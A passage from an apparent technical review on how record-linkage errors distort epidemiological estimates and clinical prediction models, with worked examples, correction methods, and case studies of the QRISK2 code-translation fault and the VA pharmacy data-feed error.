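| Software, minimum threshold | 405 | 61% | 2.76 (1.73–4.41) |
| Software, low threshold | 359 | 65% | 3.32 (2.00–5.51) |
| Software, medium threshold | 235 | 75% | 2.37 (0.96–5.87) |
| Software, high threshold | 106 | 90% | 1.70 (0.17–16.87) |

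At the minimum threshold, the interval's upper limit is 4.41, below the true estimate of 4.98. The analysis includes all 405 people, but only 248 of them are linked to the right record.

The drop from 4.98 to 2.76 is close to what the factor 1 − λ would give, but probably by coincidence. On the logarithmic scale that these models use, the effect is 1.61 with the true links and 1.02 with the software's, and 0.61 × 1.61 is 0.98. If the software had only swapped outcomes among the 405 patients, the share who registered for care would have stayed at 29%, but it fell to between 17% and 19%. A false match here attached a patient to one of about 100,000 records in the population register, most of them for people with no reason to register for HIV care. The error therefore usually erased an outcome, as a lost death certificate does, and 61% of 29% is about 18%. False matches were also more common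 among the clinic patients, who therefore lost more registrations than the survey patients. The bias arises as in the 70%-and-90% example, except that false matches rather than missed ones erased the outcomes.

The high threshold gave the fewest false links but the worst estimate. Part of this is chance, since the interval from 0.17 to 16.87 is compatible with almost any effect. But the smaller sample doesn't fully explain the loss of precision. Cutting the sample from 405 to 106 people should roughly double the standard error, but it rose almost sixfold. The software was more likely to miss clinic patients, who were already the smaller group, so the high-threshold analysis probably had very few of them left.

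South London gave a much calmer result. Jewell, Broadbent and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of matching error on linked mortality outcome*, had 265,300 mental health patients linked to national hospital and death records, and 93.7% of them matched. The mental health trust also kept its own dates of death, which came from care teams and from weekly checks against a national record. The team estimated the odds of death for each diagnosis from both sources:

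| Characteristic | Odds ratio for death, trust's own data | Odds ratio, linked data |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 1.48 | 1.50 |
| Substance misuse | 1.39 | 1.36 |
| Learning disability | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| Schizophrenia and related disorders | 1.08 | 1.05 |

The schizophrenia result lost statistical significance, but only because the original 1.08 was barely significant. None of these shifts would change how a doctor thinks about a patient.

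This study was protected partly because the service looked for each person on England's national patient list before looking for a death. The researchers could therefore tell people who weren't found from people who were found but had no recorded death, and they left out the first group. Counting that group as survivors would have given 28,161 deaths where the trust had 30,173. The shortfall would have been 5.8% among White patients and 10.4% among Black patients, enough to shift a comparison of their death rates by about 5%.

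Leaving out unmatched patients can also bias an estimate if the dead and the living match at different rates. In Jewell and colleagues' study the rates differed only slightly, with 96.3% of patients who had died matching, compared with 93.4% of those still alive. When they gave extra weight to matched patients who resembled the unmatched ones, the results barely changed.

The study leaves some room for doubt because the team did not look for false matches. The trust's death dates also come partly from tracing patients in national records, so patients with poor identifying details may be missing from both sources. Still, about 98% of these patients had a national number to match on, whereas the Tanzanian software had no shared number.

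So the results are compatible. Linkage that uses a reliable national ID number, a large sample, and an explicit category for records not found will usually leave a ratio close to the truth. Linkage by name and village, where errors are concentrated in the groups being compared, can halve the ratio. In both settings, linkage errors distort absolute risks more easily than ratios.

### Stricter matching changes who is in the study

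*Causal Record Linkage* (Robach, Hof and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected estimate equals the effect among the linked people multiplied by one minus the share of false links. Raising the match threshold reduces false links, which brings that multiplier close to 1, but it also changes which people are linked. Linkage software is most confident about patients with unusual details, so a strict threshold drops patients whose details are common.

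One test used 1,194 women who appeared in both of two files from an American health study, where an identifier revealed the true pairs. The software linked the women on ethnicity, age, bands of height and weight, and a fragment of the identifier. The linked data were then used to estimate how taking up exercise affects the level of a hormone. Among the true pairs, the average effect was −18. With a moderate cut-off for accepting links, about 500 women remained and 10% of the links were false, and the two best estimation methods came within about 6 units of the true effect on average. With a stricter cut-off, and presumably fewer false links, the estimates had the wrong sign, at around +15.

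They advise running the linkage at many cut-offs and tracking both the estimated share of false links and how much the linked patients differ from everyone in the starting file. They pick the strictest cut-off at which the linked patients still resemble the starting file, require a minimum number of people in each group (100 in their example), and abandon the question if no cut-off qualifies. They then fit a model of the outcome to the linked patients and apply it to the whole starting file. In a simulation with 3% false links, this step reduced the error in the estimates from between 1.3 and 2.2 units to between 0.1 and 0.2. It corrects for selection but not for the false links. It also fails if whole types of patient are missing from the linked group, since the model must then extrapolate to patients unlike any it was fitted to.

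### Correcting an estimate after linkage

When mismatches are random and λ is known, dividing the observed difference by 1 − λ corrects the bias. Here, 7.2 points divided by 0.9 gives the true difference of 8. Wrongly assuming that λ is 20% would give 9, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected 7.2.

The linked data alone may contain no information about λ. Apparent risks of 9.6% and 2.4% fit equally well with perfect linkage and true risks of 9.6% and 2.4%, or with 10% false links and true risks of 10% and 2%. To estimate λ, an analyst needs more information, such as the match weights, a checked sample of links, or an outcome measured on a scale fine enough for another person's value to stand out.

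Slawski's correction uses all of these where they exist. It treats the linked file as a mixture of correct links, whose outcomes follow the model, and false links, whose outcomes are drawn from the whole population. It estimates the chance that each record's link is false, gives doubtful records less weight, refits the model, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

In the kidney example with λ = 10%, 2.4% of patients without kidney disease appear to have died. Their own deaths account for 1.8 points, and other people's deaths, linked to them by mistake, account for 0.6. A recorded death in this group therefore has a 25% chance of being a false match. The chance is only 6% for patients with kidney disease, because more of them actually die. Weighting each record by the probability that its match is correct recovers the true risks of 10% with kidney disease and 2% without.

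The method cannot tell a real but unexpected result from a linkage error. A patient whose creatinine jumps from 80 to 180 may have failing kidneys or may have been linked to someone else's blood result, and the method discounts his record either way.

The assumptions are demanding. The analyst must have measured everything that affects both treatment and outcome. Among patients with the same measured traits, the chance of a false link must not depend on whether they were treated or how well they would do. The two records in a false match must be unrelated, which is doubtful when the software requires both to show the same age. The outcome model must also be correct, since it determines which records look suspicious.

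Checking a random sample of links relaxes that last condition, provided the reviewer makes no mistakes and the models for treatment and for false links are correct. Keeping only the links the reviewer approves would not work, because some kinds of patient are easier to link correctly than others and would be overrepresented in the study.

Bukke and Slawski (2025), in *Relaxing the Assumption of Strongly Non-Informative Linkage Error in Secondary Regression Analysis*, drop another common assumption, that false matches are unrelated to the traits in the analysis. Researchers often use age, for example, both to link records and to predict the outcome. Bukke and Slawski tested their method on a survey of Italian incomes, where they knew the correct links and deliberately scrambled some of them. At the lower scrambling rates, most of the scrambled links belonged to people with typical incomes.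 The regression predicted a person's 2010 income from their 2008 income, and the correct slope was 0.81.

| Share of links scrambled | Slope without correction | Slope with the new correction |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 15% | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| 30% | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.12 | 0.76 |

The correction rescues the analysis at mismatch rates of 30% and 50%, but does more harm than the mismatches themselves at 5% and 15%. Bukke and Slawski attribute this to the difficulty of modelling mismatches when there are few of them, and suggest telling the method roughly how many to expect. The uncorrected figures also look slightly better than they otherwise would because they come from a form of regression that already resists outliers. Even so, the English linkages with false-match rates around or below 1% are far below the range in which this correction helped.

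Bukke and Slawski assume that false matches don't depend on the outcome itself, because they doubt that anyone could estimate the relation otherwise. They also assume that missed matches do no harm. Neither assumption would be safe in Tanzania, where linkage success varied with whether people had registered for care.

Most analysts receive a linked file from someone else, often without the match weights, so they cannot judge which of these situations they are in. Sharing the match probabilities would help, as would a modest audit. If a reviewer checks 500 random links and finds 50 wrong, the 95% confidence interval for λ is about 7.4% to 12.6%. In the kidney example, correcting with values in that range gives a difference of 7.8 to 8.2 points, and the true difference is 8.

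## What happens to a prediction model trained on badly linked records?

If linkage misses a fifth of all deaths at random, the risk ratio is unchanged. A prediction model is affected more because it estimates each patient's absolute risk, which a doctor may use to decide whether to start or withhold a treatment.

Linkage errors corrupt a model's inputs (the patient facts from which it computes a risk) or its labels (the recorded outcomes that developers train it to predict).

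### Wrong inputs and wrong labels

In the kidney example, half the patients have kidney disease, and the risk of death is 10% with the disease and 2% without it. Suppose 40% of the patients with the disease were diagnosed at a clinic whose records aren't linked to the hospital's. Out of 1,000 patients, 700 then have a chart without the diagnosis. Of these, 500 are healthy and 200 are ill, and 10 of the healthy patients and 20 of the ill ones die. A model trained on all 1,000 charts learns a risk of 10% for patients with the diagnosis and 4.3% (30 out of 700) for those without it.

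The 4.3% is correct in one sense, since people with such charts do die at that rate in this hospital. But it is twice the true risk of the healthy patients and less than half that of the 200 ill ones. The average prediction is also right only while the linkage fault stays the same. If the hospital joins the clinic's records next year, the model will correctly predict 10% for the 200 ill patients but still predict 4.3% for the healthy ones, so the average predicted risk will be 7.1% in a group where 6% die.

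Wrong labels do their damage from the start. Let r(x) be the true risk for patients with inputs x, and c(x) the share of their deaths that reach the file. A model trained on the recorded deaths then approaches

recorded risk at x = c(x) × r(x)

and no amount of data will take it to r(x). A larger file only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If c is the same for everyone, the model still ranks patients correctly and all its risks are too low by the same factor. If c varies, the ranking suffers too.

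A more flexible model can make the effects of linkage errors worse. Homeless patients' records are harder to link, for example, so their deaths are more likely to be missing from the data. A flexible model that uses the address field can learn this pattern and underestimate their risk of death, whereas a simple model that uses only age and creatinine cannot pick it up.

More data helps against some random errors. *The Impact of Record Linkage on Learning from Feature Partitioned Data* (Nock, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) proves that under certain conditions a classifier trained on imperfectly linked records converges to the one that perfect links would have produced. The conditions are strict. An earlier paper, *Entity Resolution and Federated Learning get a Federated Resolution* (Nock, Hardy and colleagues, 2018), requires that when individual errors are large, the number of swapped records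 grow no faster than the square root of the file size. If 100 swaps are acceptable among 10,000 records, only about 1,000 are acceptable among a million, so the mismatch rate has to fall from 1% to 0.1%. Linkage software that makes 1% false matches will keep making about 1% as the file grows, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### Hospital records with and without insurance claims

Measuring how much this matters requires a second source that shows what the hospital's records left out. In *The impact of electronic health record discontinuity on prediction modeling*, Kar, Bessette and colleagues (2023) used claims from Medicare, the American public insurance for people aged 65 and over. Medicare pays for care at any hospital, so its claims show diagnoses and stays that are missing from a single hospital network's records. The team linked claims from 2007 to 2017 to the records of two networks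 in Massachusetts, using policy number, birth date and sex, and 98.7% of the links succeeded. All the patients had a cardiovascular condition or took a drug for one. The team trained the models on the 180,950 patients from the first network and validated them on the 103,061 from the second.

The study therefore examined care whose records had never been linked to the hospital's. For a model, this is the same as linkage that missed every match with an outside record. The results don't apply to false matches.

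Kar and colleagues divided the patients by how much of their care the network's own records were likely to cover. An existing algorithm predicts this from signs such as routine visits, screening tests and repeated appointments with the same doctor. The team classed the top 20% as well covered and the other 80% as fragmented. For each group, they trained models to predict a major cardiovascular event (a heart attack or stroke), a major bleed, or death within one year. They tried five types of model: logistic regression, LASSO (a variant of logistic regression that drops weak inputs), and three methods that combine many decision trees (random forests, gradient boosting and Bayesian additive regression trees). They kept the best model for each task.

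Across the two networks, the hospital records alone contained 21.0% to 28.1% of the non-fatal events in the fragmented group and 55.4% to 66.1% in the well-covered group. The table shows results for the validation network. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who has the outcome above one who does not, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Outcome | Patients' records | Events found in hospital records | Event rate, hospital records only | Event rate, claims added | AUROC, hospital records only | AUROC, claims added |
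|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular event | Fragmented | 28.1% | 7.5% | 26.8% | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| Cardiovascular event | Well covered | 59.9% | 12.0% | 20.0% | 0.835 | 0.802 |
| Major bleed | Fragmented | 24.1% | 4.5% | 18.7% | 0.662 | 0.567 |
| Major bleed | Well covered | 55.4% | 8.0% | 14.4% | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| Death | Fragmented | 80.5% | 7.3% | 9.1% | 0.744 | 0.743 |
| Death | Well covered | 88.5% | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.848 | 0.849 |

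When evaluated against outcomes that included claims data, the models for well-covered patients did better than those for the fragmented group on all three tasks, scoring 0.802 against 0.659 for cardiovascular events, 0.635 against 0.567 for bleeds and 0.849 against 0.743 for death. They did better despite having about 37,000 training patients, compared with about 144,000 for the fragmented group. Changing the model type did not eliminate the fragmented group's disadvantage, and no type was consistently best.

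### Are the two groups comparable?

Kar and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the records. But they tested each model on patients from its own group, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of poor training data from the effect of poor inputs at test time or of any differences between the patients themselves.

Merola, Schneeweiss and colleagues, in *Advancing an Algorithm for the Identification of Patients with High Data-Continuity*, updated the sorting algorithm using data from 264,099 Medicare patients in two Boston-area networks. They compared 40 variables, such as drugs taken and diseases diagnosed, in the hospital records alone and in the hospital records with claims added. The average discrepancy in the 20% of patients the algorithm ranked highest was about a quarter of that in the rest. The two groups had similar scores for other illnesses, calculated from claims.

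But that score leaves out a lot, as Merola and colleagues acknowledge, including frailty, the severity of each illness and living conditions. The death rates in Kar's study suggest that these factors matter. In the validation network, 9.1% of the fragmented group died within the year, compared with 4.5% of the well-covered group. The algorithm rates people higher for cancer screening, vaccinations and general check-ups, and lower for an emergency visit. People who attend a colon cancer screening are probably healthier than others of the same age with the same diagnoses.

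The spread of risk among patients affects AUROC, because it is easier to rank patients whose risks are far apart than patients who are all moderately ill. Two equally good models can therefore score differently only because their test patients differ in this spread.

Poor labels can't explain much of the gap between the groups in predicting death. Hospital records contained most of the deaths in both groups, and adding the claims changed the AUROC by only 0.001, yet the gap was still 0.106, compared with 0.143 for cardiovascular events. The gap for death must therefore come mostly from poorer inputs or from differences between the patients. Running both models on the same patients would separate these two explanations, as would deleting visits from the charts of well-covered patients and retraining.

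*The effects of misclassification in routine healthcare databases* checked more than 2,000 patient files by hand to see how errors in coded data affect the CHA2DS2-VASc score, which predicts strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat by adding up points for age, sex and a few illnesses. Many of the inputs were wrong, but the score's overall performance did not suffer. Two things protected it. Age and sex are seldom wrong in a chart, and the points were fixed in advance instead of being fitted to the faulty data. A model that takes hundreds of inputs from a chart and learns its weights there lacks both protections.

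### A test with the same fault as the training data

A hospital without access to claims would see only the sixth column of the table. For the fragmented group, the cardiovascular model scored 0.750 on patients from a network not used in training, compared with 0.740 in the training network, so it would appear to have passed external validation without any loss. Against the fuller outcomes, it scored 0.659. The bleeding model fell from a mediocre 0.662 to 0.567, which is not far from guessing.

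Incomplete labels can raise a model's measured performance because its inputs often contain information about why events are missing from the records. Suppose half of a hospital's patients get most of their care there and the other half mostly go elsewhere. In each half, 20% have a heart attack within the year. The hospital records 60% of the heart attacks in the first half and 20% in the second, so its files show rates of 12% and 4%. A model whose only input is which half a patient belongs to has no information about heart attack risk, so its AUROC is 0.50 when measured against all the heart attacks, but it is 0.64 when measured against the hospital's files.

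The inputs in Kar's study included the number of office visits and drugs in the chart, which are good indicators of where a patient goes for care. A model can therefore score well by predicting who will both have an event and go to this hospital for it. Testing in a second network doesn't reveal this if that network's records are incomplete for the same reason.

Models that predict readmission are especially vulnerable to missed links, because a patient who returns to a different hospital is counted as not readmitted. Two models published in 2026 have this problem. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, a study of 40,971 discharges from a Taiwanese hospital, counted only returns to that hospital. *Development and external validation of a prediction model for 90-day readmission*, which covers elderly patients with lung disease, mainly captured returns to the same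 hospital. Its developers say that comparisons between groups of patients would mostly hold if the hospitals missed readmissions at similar rates across those groups, but they could not rule out differences between institutions.

### Risks that are 3.6 times too low

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risk and how often the outcome occurs. AUROC does not measure it, because dividing every predicted risk by ten would leave the ranking, and hence the AUROC, unchanged.

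In Kar's fragmented group the hospital records showed cardiovascular events in 7.5% of patients, and the records with claims showed them in 26.8%. A model fitted perfectly to the hospital's labels would predict 7.5% on average, about 3.6 times too low. If doctors offered treatment at a predicted risk of 10%, most of these patients would fall below the line, although their average risk is far above it. For bleeds the factor would be 4.2, for death only about 1.2. (The factors follow from the event rates. The study compared the models by how well they ranked patients.)

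Multiplying every prediction by a constant would not correct this. Across the two groups, 3.0 times as many patients have cardiovascular events in the claims as in the hospital records. Applying that factor would raise the fragmented group's average prediction from 7.5% to 22.6%, still below the true 26.8%, and the well-covered group's from 12.0% to 36%, above the true 20%.

The hospital's own records also put the groups in the wrong order of risk. In those records, the well-covered patients appear to be at greater risk, at 12.0% against 7.5%, but with claims added they are at lower risk, at 20.0% against 26.8%. A model trained on all the patients could learn that having many recorded visits and prescriptions indicates higher risk and that having few indicates lower risk, which would be wrong in this population.

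Dutch researchers measured a similar effect without any linkage problem. In *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data*, they built models on 89,491 patients, 6,736 of whom had a first major cardiovascular event. When they identified events by diagnosis codes alone, instead of by diagnosis and medication codes together, the model systematically underestimated risk. The calibration intercept was 0.84, which on the usual logarithmic scale means about 2.3 times as many events as predicted. Dropping every patient with a missing value made the model overestimate risk, with an intercept of −0.52, or about 0.6 times as many events as predicted. So a developer who notices that some links have failed can't simply delete those patients and assume the rest are representative.

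### One patient in both the training and the test set

Careful developers split data into training and test sets by patient rather than by visit, so that the model can't score well by memorising people. But the software tells patients apart by their identifiers, and a patient with a duplicate record has two, so the same person can end up in both sets.

If 1,000 of 10,000 patients have a second chart and a random split puts 80% of charts into the training set, the chance that a patient has one chart in the training set and the other in the test set is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. About 320 patients will therefore be in both sets, and their charts will make up about 15% of the 2,200 in the test set. A duplicate rate of 10% is high but within the range that hospitals report.

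In *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2023) used brain scans from four large studies to predict young people's age, attention problems and results on a reasoning test. They then repeated the tests with 5%, 10% or 20% of the participants duplicated, as if by accident. The correlation between predicted and actual values, which is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one, rose at every level of duplication. In one of the four studies, with 20% duplicated, it rose by 0.04 from 0.80 for age, by 0.14 from 0.30 for the reasoning test, and by 0.28 from 0.01 for attention problems, so a model with no predictive ability appeared modestly successful.

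Those were exact copies, whereas a patient's two charts usually hold different visits. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (2026) comes closer to that case because it includes 54 people with more than one recording each. When the training data contained none of a person's recordings, a neural network's error on that person was 0.2177. When it contained a different recording of the same person, the error fell 29%, to 0.1556, because people are consistent enough over time for one recording to help the model predict another.

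Having the same person in the training and test sets can greatly inflate a model's score if the outcome is a fixed trait of that person. *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database* (2026) re-examined published models that diagnose sleep disorders from short segments of a night's recording. When segments from the same sleeper could appear in both sets, two of the models scored 0.986 and 0.991. When each sleeper was kept in one set, scores were between 0.190 and 0.342. A sleeper's diagnosis is the same in every segment, so a model can get it right by recognising the sleeper. This is an extreme case because practically every patient was in both sets, and duplicate charts would inflate scores much less.

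Overlap between the patients in the training and test sets sometimes makes no difference. *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events* tested nine models that look for drug side effects in doctors' notes. Of the 217 test notes, 18 came from patients who also had notes in the training set. Removing those 18 raised the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity, by 0.5 to 2 percentage points. A side effect is specific to one note rather than a permanent trait of the patient, so having seen the patient in training helps little. With only 18 notes involved, a small inflation of the scores could also have gone unnoticed.

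Duplicate records are most concerning when the outcome is lasting, such as a chronic disease, and when the model would predict poorly without them. Death within a year is an intermediate case. If a patient died, both charts may record the death and show similar blood results, which would make the death much easier for the model to predict.

Developers need a patient identifier to check for this problem, and some datasets no longer have one. The Taiwanese readmission study had no stable patient number, so its developers treated repeated stays as independent and could not say how many people they had studied. They trained on discharges from 2017 and tested on 2018, so anyone admitted in both years was in both sets. *Use of machine learning models to predict mechanical ventilation, ECMO, and mortality*, a study of COVID-19 patients, had also dropped patient identifiers, and its developers went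 back to the database to estimate the overlap. They argue that the overlap reflects real practice, since hospitals do apply models to returning patients. That is fair if the hospital will use the model only on its own patients, with the same proportion of returning and new ones. Even then, the score does not show how well the model predicts outcomes for new patients.

### Deaths that never reach the file

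In *Survival analysis under imperfect record linkage using historic census data*, Marks-Anglin, Barg and colleagues (2024) looked for death records of 4,514 people counted in the 1930 census in Ambler, an asbestos-manufacturing town in Pennsylvania. They found records for 2,440 of them, or 54%. An analyst who treated a missing death record as survival would count the other 46% as still alive, which is implausible more than 90 years after the census.

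Hospital datasets have the same ambiguity, but it is harder to notice because the results don't look absurd. In Kar's fragmented group, the hospital records contained only 80.5% of the deaths, so a death rate of 9.1% would look like 7.3%. A model trained on those labels would understate risk by about a fifth. A hospital that bought a sound model and checked it against its own incomplete records would wrongly conclude that the model overstates risk, and might scale its predictions down.

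Missing deaths also tend to be unevenly distributed across patient groups. If unmatched patients in the South London data were counted as survivors, a model trained on those data would underestimate Black patients' risk of death, because a larger share of their deaths would be missing. Removing ethnicity from the inputs would not reliably prevent this, since a patient's address or clinic can provide much of the same information.

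Developers have to decide how to count patients whose outcomes they don't know. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) covers 1,399 patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford, of whom 297 were known to have died within a year and 116 were lost to follow-up before the year was up. The death rate is 23% if those 116 are left out and 21% if they are counted as alive. The standard method for incomplete follow-up, which counts each patient as alive until the last contact and as unknown afterwards, gives 22%. The choice hardly changes the overall death rate here because so few patients were lost.

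It changed the measured quality of Stanford's own model more. Gensheimer and colleagues report that its positive predictive value, here the share of flagged patients who died, was 0.65 when the lost patients were excluded and 0.40 when they were counted as alive. But the 0.65 cannot be right. The model flagged 484 patients, and 65% of 484 is 315, more than the 297 who died. Gensheimer and colleagues also report that the model flagged 75% of the patients who died, which is about 223 of the 484, or 0.46. The real fall was therefore probably from 0.46 to 0.40. If the cut-off stayed the same, roughly 70 of the 116 lost patients must have been flagged. That is about 60%, compared with 38% of the patients whose fate was known, which suggests that some of the lost patients had died without the hospital learning of it and that some correct predictions were therefore counted as errors.

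The other model in that comparison, from the large EHR vendor Epic, predicts death within a year for adults in general. The hospitals that contributed its training data also supplied the dates of death, and it is unknown whether they used a good source such as the national death index. Epic reports an AUROC of 0.86 for cancer patients, compared with 0.73 at Stanford. Poor death data may have contributed to the lower AUROC, but the Stanford patients all had advanced cancer, which makes them harder to rank than a mix of early and late cases, and the model does not use cancer stage.

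Marks-Anglin and colleagues used simulations to compare ways of handling missing death dates. Using only the people whose deaths they could find worked worse than filling in each missing date several times, based on the survival of similar people who had lived at least as long. All the methods they tested assume that, among people with the same recorded traits, the chance of finding a death record does not depend on when the person died. That assumption is doubtful for a hospital, because a dying patient may move in with relatives in another state, and the hospital's file then ends with a routine appointment.

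### The experiment that is missing

Nobody seems to have published a study that deliberately breaks a known share of the links in a clinical prediction model's training data, retrains the model and measures how much worse it performs. The evidence on how linkage errors affect such models is therefore indirect. Kar and colleagues studied records that were incomplete, not wrongly joined. Rosenblatt and colleagues deliberately added duplicates, but to brain-scan data.

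The nearest thing to an injection experiment is in the 2018 paper by Nock and colleagues. They took fifteen public datasets, on subjects including wine quality, credit cards, breast tumours and blood donors, and split the columns of each between two imaginary organisations that shared only a few columns. They put errors into as many as 30% of the shared values on one side, used software to rejoin the rows by similarity, and trained a classifier on the result.

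The damage ranged from none to severe. It depended mostly on how often the software joined rows with different outcomes, which varied from almost never to about 24% of the time. If a man who died receives the creatinine of another man who died, the model still trains on a value associated with death. On the credit card data, where about 15% of rows had a partner with the opposite outcome, forcing the software to join only rows with the same outcome improved the results by almost 20%. On most of the datasets, at least one version of the imperfect linkage did as well as perfect linkage or slightly better.

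Using the outcome to guide record linkage would be risky in a hospital. If software chooses between two candidate blood results by picking the one that better fits a patient who died, the training inputs will contain a hint of the outcome that is missing for patients who are still alive.

Nock and colleagues also found that a model trained on badly linked records still correctly classified the examples that a model trained on perfectly linked records had classified most confidently. On the white wine data, this held for every example more than 0.5 from the dividing line, on a scale that reached about 3. The mistakes were among the borderline cases, which in a clinic are the patients for whom a doctor is most likely to consult a model.

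A clinical version would need records whose links are known to be correct, such as the English maternity data in which mother and baby share a record. Researchers could swap the blood results of 1%, 5% and 10% of patients, first at random and then mostly among the groups for whom linkage usually fails. Testing each resulting model on both clean and damaged records would show how much of the harm comes from errors in the training data and how much from errors in the live input.

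## Which deployed clinical algorithms have failed because of faulty data feeds?

Without such an experiment, the best evidence about live input comes from accidents. Several clinical algorithms have run on faulty data for months or years, and regulators, inspectors and hospital researchers have published accounts of these failures. Two of the algorithms, QRISK2 (for heart attacks and strokes) and QCovid (for death from COVID-19), are statistical models that calculate a risk using weights learned from past patients. The others are hand-written rules, such as the drug-safety check in hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA).

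QRISK2 and the VA's check failed because integration faults corrupted correct entries from the right patient's record on the way to the algorithm. QCovid ran on records with gaps, which officials filled with deliberately cautious guesses. No investigator traced any of these failures to a false match.

### QRISK2: seven years of mistranslated codes

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. English GPs used it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. SystmOne, a record system made by the company TPP, could fill in the calculator from the patient's chart before the GP opened it.

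GP systems store diagnoses and treatments as codes. QRISK2 used Read 2 codes and TPP's SystmOne used CTV3 codes, so joining them required a translation table. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), some codes had dropped out of QRISK2 before TPP built it into SystmOne, and translation errors made the problem worse.

If the table that matches codes to diseases has no entry for a patient's diagnosis, the calculator treats the patient as free of the disease and the score comes out too low. If the table matches an unrelated code to that disease, the score comes out too high. The UK regulator of medicines and medical devices, MHRA (2016), confirmed that patients may have received scores that were too high or too low. The formula was sound. In *QRISK2 review process*, a letter to GPs from NHS England, Geddes explained that scores were correct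 if the doctor had cleared the form and entered the details by hand, and that the online version of QRISK2 did not have the fault.

The errors went back to 2009. TPP estimated that they affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or about 100 at each of 2,600 practices. That is probably the number of patients whose records needed checking, not the number with wrong scores, because NHS England also told practices to expect up to about 100 reviews each. The review lists came from comparing each patient's old score with a new one based on current data, so some patients were listed only because they had grown older or sicker since the first score. The lists also left out patients whose score had been wrong by a point or two if the error did not move them across a treatment threshold.

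TPP identified the errors in April 2016. Doctors were unlikely to spot them, since a score of 9% looks normal even when the correct score is 11%. A GP could have caught the fault by entering the same patient's details by hand and comparing the two results, but the automatic form was meant to save that typing.

TPP asked GPs to stop using the calculator while it investigated. By June 2016 it had a corrected translation table, made with help from the MHRA and the national health IT body, HSCIC, and GPs could use the tool again. The old scores took more work. NHS England's clinical directors ranked the patients to review according to whether the new score fell on the other side of a treatment threshold:

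| Priority | Current treatment | Original score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statin | Below 20% | 20% or higher, or the patient has a condition that calls for statins anyway |
| 2 | No statin | Below 10% | 10% to 20% |
| 3 | Statin | 10% or higher | Below 10% |
| 4 | High blood pressure, no drug for it | Below 20% | 20% or higher |

The thresholds also changed during those seven years. NICE, which writes England's clinical guidelines, recommended statins from a risk of 20% until 2014 and from 10% afterwards. An error that lowered a patient's calculated risk from 12% to 9% would not have affected treatment in 2013 but could have meant the patient was not offered a statin in 2015.

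For patients already taking a statin, a new score below 10% might mean that the first score was wrong or that the drug had lowered their cholesterol, which the formula uses. NHS England advised doctors to tell these patients that nobody knew their correct untreated score. The patients could then stay on the statin or try stopping it, with a new score every year.

The repair depended on record linkage. HSCIC traced patients who had left a SystmOne practice and sent their NHS number and their old and new scores to their current GP. Patients it couldn't trace would not have learned of the error this way.

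The MHRA judged the overall risk to patients to be low. TPP said that most changes were too small to affect treatment, and that only a "handful" of patients had crossed a threshold because of the error and would need to see their GP. Even one such patient per practice would be 2,600 people. Neither organisation estimated how many heart attacks or strokes the error may have caused, and doing so would be hard. If 100 people with a true ten-year risk of 12% went without a statin because of a wrong score, about 12 would have a heart attack or stroke in that time, but most of those 12 would have had one even with a statin.

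### Veterans Affairs: the right pills with the wrong numbers

The VA's drug-safety check is rule-based software that compares each drug a doctor orders with the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies, and warns the doctor of a dangerous combination or a duplicate. Since October 2020 the VA has been moving its hospitals from an old record system, VistA, to a new one from Oracle Health (formerly Cerner). Some veterans visit hospitals on both systems, so a shared database, the Health Data Repository, passes their prescriptions and allergies from the new system to the old one. The check identifies each drug by a number.

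*Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA Office of Inspector General, 2024) describes an error in Oracle Health's code that affected records of prescriptions from the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions. When the pharmacy processed a prescription together with at least one other, the code could send the wrong drug number to the repository used by hospitals on the old system. Veterans still received the right pills, and the new system's own records were correct.

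Those hospitals' software then checked new orders against drugs the patient was not taking. For example, if a veteran takes the blood thinner warfarin but the repository lists an antacid instead, a doctor at a hospital on the old system who orders a painkiller that can cause bleeding with warfarin will see no warning. In other cases, the software warned about drug combinations the patient was not taking. While investigating the wrong numbers, staff found more faults in the same data feed. Prescriptions and allergies were missing or duplicated, drugs that a doctor had stopped still appeared as current, and some allergy warnings failed to appear or appeared for the wrong drug.

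The widely quoted figure of 250,000 exposed veterans includes everyone who might have been affected. About 190,000 had received a prescription at a hospital on the new system and 126,000 had an allergy recorded there, with 68,000 in both groups. The VA counted them all because it couldn't tell whose data were wrong. About 120,000 of the 250,000 were affected by wrong drug numbers, and about 67,000 of those had also received care and prescriptions at hospitals on the old system, where the error could do harm.

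On 31 March 2023, a doctor at an old-system hospital prescribed a drug and became suspicious of a warning that it interacted with another drug the patient was taking. Staff there knew that the two drugs don't interact. By the end of the day, VA specialists had found that the feed was giving different drugs the same number, a fault that had been present for more than two years. Oracle Health had tested the feed beforehand, but the VA's test plan only covered sending the data to the repository, and nobody checked whether the data were still correct when old-system hospitals retrieved them.

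Doctors get no sign that anything is wrong when a warning is missing, whereas a false warning can make them suspicious. Even so, false warnings may have gone unreported for months, because doctors routinely dismiss alerts they think are mistaken.

Oracle Health patched the code on 7 April 2023, a week after the discovery. The patch corrected new prescriptions but not old entries, and the data of the 120,000 veterans were still wrong in December. The VA's pharmacy council had withdrawn its request for Oracle Health to resend the data. Since VA prescriptions are valid for at most a year, the council reasoned that the last wrong entries would expire by April 2024. The VA later described a script that marked entries inactive once they were 485 days old, which meant the last wrong entries would stay active until August 2024, sixteen months after the patch.

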